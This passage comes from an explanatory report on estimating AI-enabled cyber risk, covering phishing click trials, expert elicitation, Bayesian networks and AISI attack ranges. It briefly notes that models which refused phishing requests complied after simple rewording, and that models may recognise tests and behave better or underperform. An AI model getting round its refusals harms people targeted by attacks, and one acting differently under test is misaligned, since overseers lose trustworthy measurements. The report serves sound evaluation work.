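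The trial doesn't show that AI had become worse at phishing, because the emails came from templates, apparently without research into each recipient, and the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study of emails. The trial also had no control group, so it can't measure uplift. Heiding and Lermen call the twelve people "compromised", but the link only took them to a page that explained the study.

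The trial also cannot rank the AI models. Eight of the 91 emails from Meta's models got a click, and none of the 33 from GPT did. But if GPT's emails had been just as effective as Meta's, all 33 would still have gone without a click about one time in 20.

Two studies from 2026 measured the step less directly, by surveying people instead of recording clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports how suspicious people found AI-written emails, because testing such emails on their intended targets raises ethical concerns. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* said whether they would click, and they were more likely to say yes to the most personalised messages than to the least personalised. But every message that mentioned a coworker was in the most personalised group, so the coworker's name may explain part of the difference. What people say they would do is also a weak guide to what they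 do when busy. An assessor who wants a current click rate would do better to run a new trial than to adjust the 54% using these surveys.

### When few people complete the step

Clicks are common and quick to count, but trials are much harder when success is rare, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off. The participants spent up to eight weeks on a series of tasks without human guidance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

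Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the 6.6% baseline, this interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%. The result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling them. At the same confidence level, it rules out a roughly fivefold increase, but only for these tasks, these models and similar participants.

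The trial's results are consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate, so they don't show that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.1. A separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the interval. However, the trial does contradict the predicted level of success. With 4 successes in 77, the true rate in the AI group was probably below 13%, well below the predicted 27%.

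The tasks were harder than expected, which left the trial with little statistical power. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, but only 16 in each group if the difference were as large as in the phishing trial (12% versus 54%).

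Partial progress gave more information. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, but these results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late stage has usually passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and analyses chosen afterwards deserve less trust than planned ones. Still, if AI first helps beginners get further without finishing, an early-warning metric should detect that rise in partial success.

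Even a clear result would have covered only part of a threat pathway, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It would also have covered only the models of summer 2025. Hong and colleagues advise against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

### How experts turn a test score into a probability

Most steps are never tested in a trial. For these, SaferAI proposes testing the AI model and asking experts what its score implies for the step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges. The difficulty of each challenge can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. In the step they studied, a cybercrime group that has already used a targeted phishing email to get into a large company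 develops and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

The experts read descriptions of five challenges, which had taken the fastest team between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder. They had to assume the group could use the model freely, so the difficulty of getting past its safeguards would need a separate node.

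The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). For each challenge, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and writing down a first estimate, discussed it with their group for five minutes, and then had two and a half minutes to revise it. The researchers averaged the revised estimates. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest challenge from 75% to 30%, apparently because the discussion had cleared up a misunderstanding.

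Nine experts took part, in two groups, and five of them gave usable answers to every question. The averages below come from those five experts' final estimates.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest challenge the model can solve | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
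| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The groups had the same information but interpreted it differently. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve difficult technical problems would help them greatly. Group B saw the challenges as isolated puzzles, unlike the messy work of getting malware to function inside a real company. The groups disagreed about how closely the puzzles resemble the real work, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that building more puzzles won't resolve this. They recommend tests that are closer to the real step, such as trials that compare people with and without AI.

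Pooling all five answers for the hardest challenge gives an average of 58%, which hides this disagreement, because three experts said 70% or more and two said 38%. The average also depends on who attended. With two experts from Group A and three from Group B, it would have been about 51%. An assessor should therefore report both views, and anyone planning safeguards should consider both. On Group B's view, such a model would make the step about 1.5 times as likely as the 25% baseline, and on Group A's, nearly three times as likely.

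The researchers also fitted a curve through the answers, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed more. An assessor can use the curve to estimate a rough probability for any new model from its Cybench results. For the models of the time, the estimate was 30–35%.

SaferAI's later methodology removes some of the workshop's ambiguities. Workshop experts had asked whether a model needed to solve a challenge once or consistently, and SaferAI now tells experts to assume that it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values and their confidence that the truth lies between them, which helps to reduce overconfidence. Some workshop participants felt drawn to raise their estimates each time because every challenge had taken longer than the last. Presenting the challenges in random order would be easy and should weaken that effect.

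### What spoils a reading

An AI model's score depends partly on how hard testers try to bring out its ability, which is called elicitation. In Cybench's original tests, no model working without guidance solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested five models with its own supporting software. Murray and colleagues report that all five reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 challenges that had taken people up to 32 minutes. Three of the five, GPT-4o, o1-preview and the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had also taken the original tests, so much of the improvement probably came from the testing rather than from better models.

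Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that most models refused an explicit request for a phishing email but complied after a simple rewording. A tester who stopped at the refusal would have recorded that these models couldn't write one.

Jackson and colleagues treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. Testers can raise the bound by switching off safeguards, supplying good tools and allowing several attempts. Publishing how much effort they put in along with the score also helps. If doubling the number of attempts still raises the score noticeably, the test hasn't reached the model's limit.

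In trials with people, whether weak elicitation is a fault depends on what the trial is meant to measure. In the study by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although many used the models heavily. Such clumsy use should count in a measure of what beginners achieve today, but it probably makes the result too low as an estimate of what they could achieve next year, with more practice or easier tools.

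Faulty test items are harder to spot because the score looks normal. The third Cybench challenge in the workshop took the fastest team almost three times as long as the second, yet Group A's average estimate fell from 42% to 39%. One expert explained that the third challenge was more tedious than creative. Solving time was therefore a poor measure of difficulty for this purpose. A model that solved the third challenge would appear to have made more progress towards useful malware than it had.

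Some benchmark items are faulty. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 items reject correct answers, a model that solves 72 of the other 90 scores 72%, even though it has solved 80% of the sound items. No model can score more than 90%, so a warning set at 95% would never go off. Experts can correct this by working through the items and removing the bad ones. Old models then need to be rescored along with new ones on the remaining items, because otherwise the repair would look like a jump in ability.

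Anyone who changes a measure should do so without knowing which result the change favours. For example, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after their trial ended, but before they learned who had used AI.

A model can also score too well because the answers were in its training data. Heiding and colleagues noted that this may have happened in their test of AI phishing detection, since some of the emails came from public databases. Researchers usually guard against this by using unpublished items, as Rodriguez and colleagues did.

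Finally, a test can give an inaccurate result if its subject recognises it as a test. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their volunteers were more cautious than usual because they knew about the study and received several emails within days. An AI model may also detect a test from clues such as an invented company or an unusually tidy set of files. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, or performs below its ability, the measurement will be too low.

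When a model writes out its reasoning, testers can count the runs in which it mentions that it may be in a test. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model completes a harmful task in 30 of 100 runs and mentions a test in 20 of the other 70. Leaving those 20 out raises the success rate from 30% to 37.5%. If the model could have succeeded in all 20, the rate would be 50%. Reporting the whole range is more honest than choosing one figure, but even 50% may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can reduce this problem by building tests from records of ordinary use. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, but this can reveal a discrepancy only once people are using the model.

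## Combining the measurements into an estimate of risk

A firm that monitors its phishing pathway collects different kinds of evidence: a benchmark score for a new AI model, click rates from its own tests, a report from another company's incident team, and a security expert's opinion. Once the firm has a single number for each step, it can multiply them to get an estimate, as in 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.12 × 0.01. But multiplication doesn't show how to update a number when new evidence arrives, or how uncertain the result is. The firm can use a Bayesian network to update the numbers and simulation to estimate the uncertainty, and it can combine the two methods.

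### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network consists of nodes joined by arrows that can't form a loop. Each node has a set of possible *states*, such as "pass" and "fail", with a probability for each. An arrow from a "parent" node to a "child" node means that the child's probabilities depend on the parent's state. Each child has a table of these *conditional probabilities* for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has only a starting probability for each state, called the *prior*.

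A very small network for phishing might have four nodes (all its numbers are invented). The parent node is whether a new AI model can write phishing emails, or "lures", as convincing as an expert's. The prior probability that it can is 0.30. Arrows run from the parent to three child nodes: whether the model passes a test of this ability, whether an incident team reports expert-level lures written with the model, and whether the risk is unacceptable. The risk is unacceptable if the number of major losses the firms suffer in a year exceeds a limit they set beforehand.

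| Child node | Probability if the model has the ability | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the test | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A field report appears | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The risk is unacceptable | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Before any evidence arrives, the probability of unacceptable risk is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 0.16.

Then the model passes the test. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it has the ability, and the rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

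odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

The odds before the test are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The fraction in brackets, the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The new odds are therefore 1.93, which is a probability of 1.93/2.93, or 0.66. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability and 270 of those would pass, as would 140 of the other 700. So 270 of the 410 that pass, or 66%, have the ability.

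The field report has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, which raises the odds to 9.64 and the probability to 0.91. Each change also updates the risk node.

| Evidence so far | Probability that the model has the ability | Probability of unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Test passed | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Test passed and field report | 0.91 | 0.37 |

If the model had failed the test, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.8, and the probability that it had the ability would have fallen to 0.05. That drop depends on the 0.9, which assumes that testers nearly always bring out the ability when it exists. If they succeed only half the time, a failed test lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.21.

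### Evidence that counts twice

We could multiply the two likelihood ratios because the test and the field report were independent, meaning that once we know whether the model has the ability, neither changes the probability of the other. Two tests that use the same tasks aren't independent. Suppose a second test is an exact copy of the first and the model always gives the same answers. Once the model has passed the first test, it is certain to pass the second, so the probability that it has the ability should stay at 0.66. An assessor who multiplied by 4.5 again would wrongly raise it to 0.90.

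Most real cases lie between these extremes, and an extra node can represent what the tests share. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the answers to the shared tasks leaked into the model's training data. A model without the ability passes both tests if the answers leaked, and otherwise passes each test one time in nine. Its chance of passing one test is still 0.2, but a leak accounts for half of those passes. Its chance of passing the second test after passing the first is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/9, or 0.56. If a model with the ability passes 90% of the time either way, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.56, or 1.6, and the probability that the model has the ability rises to 0.76.

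The two passes also raise the probability of a leak from 0.10 to 0.29, which suggests testing the model next on unpublished tasks. A third pass on the same tasks would leave the probability that the model has the ability at 0.76. With unpublished tasks, a pass would raise that probability to 0.96 and a failure would lower it to 0.26.

The same mistake is easy to make with written sources. Three industry reports that repeat one company's figures amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

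### The Berkeley phishing network

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley proposed using such networks to tell when AI has made cyber risk intolerable. In their sample threshold, an AI model would cross the line if it changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could respond, or if it rapidly or dramatically changed the threat landscape. They divide attackers' methods into six areas, including reconnaissance, exploit development and social engineering (manipulating people), and examine one part of social engineering, phishing, in more detail.

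Jackson and colleagues' phishing network lists variables and the kinds of influence between them. The attacker variables are the AI's command of language, the credibility of the lure and the type of attacker. The defender variables are email filtering, the detection rate and the speed at which defenders adapt. The arrows lead to a final node, which represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also list evidence that could inform the nodes, such as attempts to get past a model's refusals, prices on criminal marketplaces, and the average time defenders take to contain an attack.

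The network remains an illustration, since the text includes no set of conditional probabilities, no worked update, and no estimate of how close any AI model is to the threshold. Jackson and colleagues call their trial models "toy" networks and acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. The network also ends early in the pathway, before the steps involving the password, the payment system and the money.

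Their own evidence shows how hard it will be to fill in the tables. They cite industry counts of 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the second quarter of 2025. This fourfold growth is useful for a node on the volume of attacks, but it began before chatbots were widely available, so someone still has to judge how much of it to attribute to AI.

They suggest combining expert opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a sample. In a hypothetical example, an expert thinks that 12% of recipients act on a lure, and the assessor gives this opinion as much weight as 50 observed emails, which is equivalent to 6 people acting out of 50. If a trial then finds that 30 of 100 people act, the combined estimate is 36 out of 150, or 24%. The expert's influence shrinks as data accumulate. The weight of 50 is a judgement, though, and a weight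 of 500 would have given an estimate of 15%.

### SaferAI's simulation

SaferAI has gone further in quantifying risk, putting a figure on each of its four factors (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage) to estimate the damage in dollars per year. Murray and colleagues also draw each of their nine scenarios as a simpler Bayesian network than the Berkeley group envisions. The parent nodes are AI benchmark scores, with arrows to the factors and to the probability of each step in the attack.

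This structure works well for estimating the total, but Murray and colleagues note that it can't produce every estimate a full network could, such as the probability that attackers succeeded at one step given that they succeeded at another.

The simulation carries the uncertainty in the experts' ranges through to the total. SaferAI fits a curve to each answer, a beta distribution for probabilities and a related one, called PERT, for quantities. The mean of a PERT distribution is

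mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

For example, an expert might think that criminals most likely make 10,000 phishing attempts a year, but could make as few as 5,000 or as many as 30,000. The mean is then 12,500. Experts tend to report the most likely value, and multiplying these values underestimates the expected number of losses when the uncertainty is mostly upward. If two of the factors in the running example had means 25% above their most likely values, the expected number of major losses would be about 1.9 a year instead of 1.2.

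A *Monte Carlo* simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible totals. Each run uses a single expert because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each 50%. Their overall estimates are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Choosing an expert separately for each step would give an average of 30% × 30%, or 9%.

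Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulation typically requires established historical datasets. The two methods are less distinct than this suggests, since SaferAI runs a simulation on a Bayesian network and takes many of the distributions from experts. Both are limited by how little anyone knows about the inputs.

### What the simulation found

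SaferAI compared attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with an AI that can reliably complete every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws taken from programmes that pay people to report them. In October 2025, the best models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

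The best AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. An AI that completed both benchmarks raised the estimates considerably further and made nearly all of them more uncertain. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. There was also no clear sign that AI lets ransomware groups move from attacking small companies to attacking large ones.

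In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top state hackers, the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The estimators thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The change in ranges alone can lower the estimate. If the range for phishing attempts above narrowed to between 8,000 and 12,000, the mean would drop from 12,500 to 10,000, even with the same most likely value. It would be unwise to read these two results as evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

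Human experts provided the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. The ransomware scenario is the main check on the rest because both humans and the model estimated it.

| | AI estimators compared with nine human experts |
|---|---|
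| Probabilities of success at each step | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk | Much lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread of opinion | Narrower |

The close agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but errors in quantities multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be only 2.7% of the correct value (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The AI estimators also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though they were told that it could do everything the less capable one could. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

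However, nobody knows whether the human experts were right. They disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. One expert's figure for a world with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied across experts from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some were probably overconfident or underconfident.

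Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities. That is reasonable for the ransomware scenario. Ranking all nine scenarios is more prone to error, because AI estimators may give more cautious estimates for some kinds of attack than for others.

### Choosing what to measure next

A risk model can be useful before anyone trusts its overall estimate, because it shows which missing information matters most. *Sensitivity analysis* does this by varying one input at a time and recording how much the estimate changes.

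In the four-node network, the 0.40 chance of unacceptable risk when the AI has the ability could depend on whether the firms' filters have adapted to AI-written lures. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they have. If the AI has the ability, the probability of unacceptable risk is 0.20 if the filters have adapted and 0.70 if they haven't, for a weighted average of 0.40. If the AI lacks the ability, the probability is 0.05 either way. The table shows how far the risk estimate would move, on average, if the firms could answer one question with certainty.

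| Question | Before any evidence | After the test and the field report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the ability? | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Have the filters adapted? | 0.07 | 0.22 |

At first, the firms would learn more from testing the AI model than from testing their own filters. Once they are fairly sure that the model has the ability, they would learn more than three times as much from testing the filters. If they kept adding model tests after that, they would be spending money on a question they had nearly answered.

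*Diagnostic reasoning* runs the network backward, from an outcome to its likely causes. If the only evidence were that the firms' losses had exceeded the limit, the probability that the model had the ability would rise from 0.30 to 0.77, and the probability that the filters had failed to adapt from 0.40 to 0.63. An investigator would have reason to check both. Jackson and colleagues suggest doing the same calculation before any harm occurs, by setting the outcome to "intolerable" and seeing which combinations of causes become most likely. Those causes are good candidates for early-warning metrics.

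SaferAI divides an increase in risk among its causes using *Shapley values*, a method for sharing a total fairly among the factors that produced it. When risk is a product of several factors and none of them fell, each factor's share is the logarithm of its fold increase divided by the logarithm of the total fold increase. Suppose AI doubled the number of phishing attempts and raised the share of recipients who act from 12% to 54%, a 4.5-fold increase. Losses would rise ninefold, from 1.2 to 10.8 a year, with the extra attempts accounting for 32% of the rise (log 2 ÷ log 9) and the more convincing emails for 68%.

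In SaferAI's scenarios, no factor was consistently the most important, although attempts per attacker never ranked first. Within the attack, the five most influential steps were getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, and causing the final damage. Their order varied by scenario. Murray and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty of the total, and found that all four factors contributed about equally. So, at least for these attacks, a defender can't expect to estimate the risk well from one metric, even an excellent one.

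The experts' estimates rose more steeply with success on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because tasks based on real software flaws are better evidence about attacks than puzzles are, or only because the selected BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. Giving experts tasks matched for difficulty from both benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Objections and replies

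The most obvious objection is that there is too little reliable data. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and security companies may exaggerate the threats that their products address. Jackson and colleagues reply that Bayesian networks have worked with little data in other fields, such as ecology, ship collisions, and chains of accidents in chemical plants. They recommend combining many sources, but accept that there may still be too little data to say anything meaningful about a threshold. The precedents show that people can build a network from expert judgement, but they are weaker evidence that it would be accurate here, because attackers, unlike chemical plants, change their behaviour to defeat safety measures.

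Yes-or-no nodes also leave out partial success. In SaferAI's models, an attacker either succeeds at a step or fails, so the models can't represent an attacker who gets in but leaves traces that make later detection more likely. Murray and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the models manageable. Nodes can have more states, but their probability tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities, while a four-state node with three four-state parents needs 192. An assessor might reasonably keep most nodes yes-or-no and add states only where partial success would change the response, such as when an employee clicks a link but then reports the email.

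Critics may also object that a figure such as 0.37 looks more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Jackson and colleagues answer that probability distributions show the uncertainty, which a single score hides. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to find where people disagree and to notice when a prediction fails. Both replies are fair, but a distribution shows only the uncertainty that people included in it. SaferAI's curves show uncertainty about the *average* annual damage, and experts find it hard to judge rare disasters when they estimate an average. A certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million have the same expected value, but a small firm could survive losing $1 million and not $100 million. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest modelling extreme losses separately and reporting the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

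The distributions also leave out feedback. If phishing became more profitable, more criminals would take it up, and firms that lost money would improve their defences. SaferAI's models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. One remedy is to also ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, since they may allow for such reactions without spelling them out. If their estimate differed greatly from the model's, the assessor would have reason to look for a missing influence but wouldn't know where to look.

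Finally, a risk model needs regular maintenance, and updating its probabilities may not be enough. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A model that treats encryption as a necessary step would give such an attack no chance of success, even with up-to-date probabilities. Somebody has to revise the steps in the pathway, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this takes dedicated research. A single firm may find the cost hard to justify, so it would make sense for an industry body or a government agency to maintain shared models that firms could adjust to their own defences.

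### Checking the model against events

There is no dataset of intolerable AI risks to check a risk model against, and Jackson and colleagues think it isn't enough to ask experts whether they broadly agree with the model. They propose adapting a set of tests that Pitchforth and Mengersen published in 2013, and give five examples.

| Type of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Do the nodes and arrows match established descriptions of attacks, such as the kill chain? |
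| Face | Do specialists think the model measures what it claims to? |
| Content | Does it cover the whole threshold, or leave out important variables? |
| Concurrent | Do its results agree with other measures of risk, such as simulated attacks by hired experts? |
| Predictive | Given only the earlier data, does it correctly predict later incidents? |

The first four checks are useful for finding mistakes, but a model could pass them all and still be wrong. Specialists may approve of a model because it contains their assumptions, and Murray and colleagues worry that showing reviewers a finished model biases their estimates toward its results. Agreement with simulated attacks is also weak evidence if the model already used their results as inputs, because this counts the same evidence twice.

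The hardest test of a network is whether it can predict attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest trying this on two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. An assessor could give a network only the data from before each case and see what probability it assigned to such an attack. A weakness of this test is that anyone building a network now knows what happened and may adjust the network to fit. It would be better to record predictions in advance, including predictions of attacks that don't happen.

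An older forecast can be checked this way. In a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson, AI matched human experts at phishing, with a 30% click rate, only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, AI and human experts both had a 54% click rate. AI had therefore reached parity by 2024, as in the model's optimistic case. The two click rates come from different settings, so the difference between them means little.

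Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no such rise appears in the annual figures, the model's makers can review it. That check comes late for early warning, and it is weak when losses are rare.

The firms can check the earlier steps much faster, because they can count the recipients who act each month. If a network predicts that a new AI model will double that number, three months of records should be enough to show whether it did. The firms can use near misses to test the later steps. At the invented rates used earlier, attackers gain about 24 footholds, reach a payment system six times and cause 1.2 major losses a year. By pooling records of these near misses, firms could find a faulty probability in the later steps well before the losses revealed it.

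## How successive AI models change the measurements

When a better AI model appears, the firms in the phishing example have to revise every probability that depends on AI, but they can keep their estimates for steps that depend only on the bank's checks. A model's ability can also change between releases under the same name, and a tester who measures only on release day will miss those changes.

### How ability grows

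Measurements usually change most when a developer trains a new model. In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over a simulated company network. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older model's score did not predict the newer one's, so a new model needs the full set of tests.

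Developers can also keep training a model after its first tests, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of tasks. Each saved version is called a *checkpoint*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) compares two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour about one time in eight. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed, so the improvement is probably real. Testers should therefore record which checkpoint produced each score, and repeat at least the most informative tests on later checkpoints.

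Users can get better results from an unchanged model by giving it a better *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run programs, keep notes and work through a long job. The model's test score can therefore go out of date without a new release to alert testers, so they need to retest old models whenever much better scaffolds become available.

The last source of growth is computing power at the time of use. Testers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the average number of steps completed in a simulated attack rose as models used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. AISI expects scores would keep rising beyond that limit, especially for recent models. Because each score applies to only one token limit, and attackers can afford more tokens as prices fall, it is better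 to publish scores at several limits and to raise the highest one over time.

Testing may also need to start before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. The research nonprofit METR has tested models at that stage. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

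### Why single steps give earlier warning

Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, a model has the same chance of succeeding at each, and a run ends at the first failure. The chance of completing the attack is then the chance of succeeding at one step raised to the 32nd power.

| Reliability at each step | Runs that complete all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 |
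| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A tester who ran a model ten times would almost certainly see no completed attack if the model succeeded at each step 80% of the time. At 90%, the tester would still have about a 70% chance of seeing none, yet the average number of steps completed would more than double, from 4 to 9. Between 90% and 98%, the rate of completed attacks rises 15-fold. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost nothing for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the models had been improving steadily.

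Retries make the jump come sooner. If a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time can try each step twice, and the tries are independent, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its completion rate rises from 3% to 72%. Against a real company, though, a failed try may alert someone, which a simulation without defenders leaves out. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack, the completion rate with one retry per step is 40%.

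Steps may also succeed or fail together. For example, a model's whole run may depend on whether it starts with a good plan. If its reliability is 99% at every step in half of its runs and 81% in the other half, the average is still 90%, but the model completes 36% of runs instead of 3%. So a tester who multiplies average reliabilities can badly underestimate the risk.

A single hard step can keep a model from completing most runs. If a model is 99% reliable at 31 steps of a 32-step pathway but succeeds at the other only 10% of the time, it completes 7% of runs. Improving that one step to 99% would raise the completion rate to 72%, but would raise the average reliability across steps by less than three percentage points. The hard step is a critical node, and an average over all the steps would hide it. Testers should report each step separately and start some runs beyond the hard step, since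 a model that gets stuck there is not tested on the later steps.

### The 32-step range

AISI's *The Last Ones* is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network on which a model can carry out an attack without harming anyone. Its 32 steps run from reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives GPT-5.5's result as 2 completions in 10 runs, while AISI's May post gives 3 in 10.

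| Model | Average steps completed | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average when no run had yet reached the end. Counting steps gave an earlier signal than counting completed runs, but only slightly, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

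Tests of single skills gave a longer warning. A British government press release from December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, a year before the first model completed the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by spring 2026, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite. At that point, GPT-5.4 had never completed the range.

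The simple arithmetic only roughly matches the results on the range. An average of 16 steps implies about 95% reliability at each step, and at that rate Opus 4.6 would complete about two runs in ten. An average of 22 steps implies nearly 98%, and at that rate Mythos Preview would complete between four and five. Both models completed fewer. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but we would expect this pattern if some later steps were harder than the earlier ones. Models on the range can also retry after a mistake, so a failure doesn't necessarily end the run.

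AISI's second range, *Cooling Tower*, simulates an attack on industrial controls. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not in the industrial part. An early obstacle can hide a model's ability at later steps, so this failure was weak evidence about whether the model could attack industrial controls. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

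Neither range had active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access. The results apply to the steps of a threat pathway that come after the break-in. They don't measure the chance of breaking in or of evading a security team.

### Doubling times

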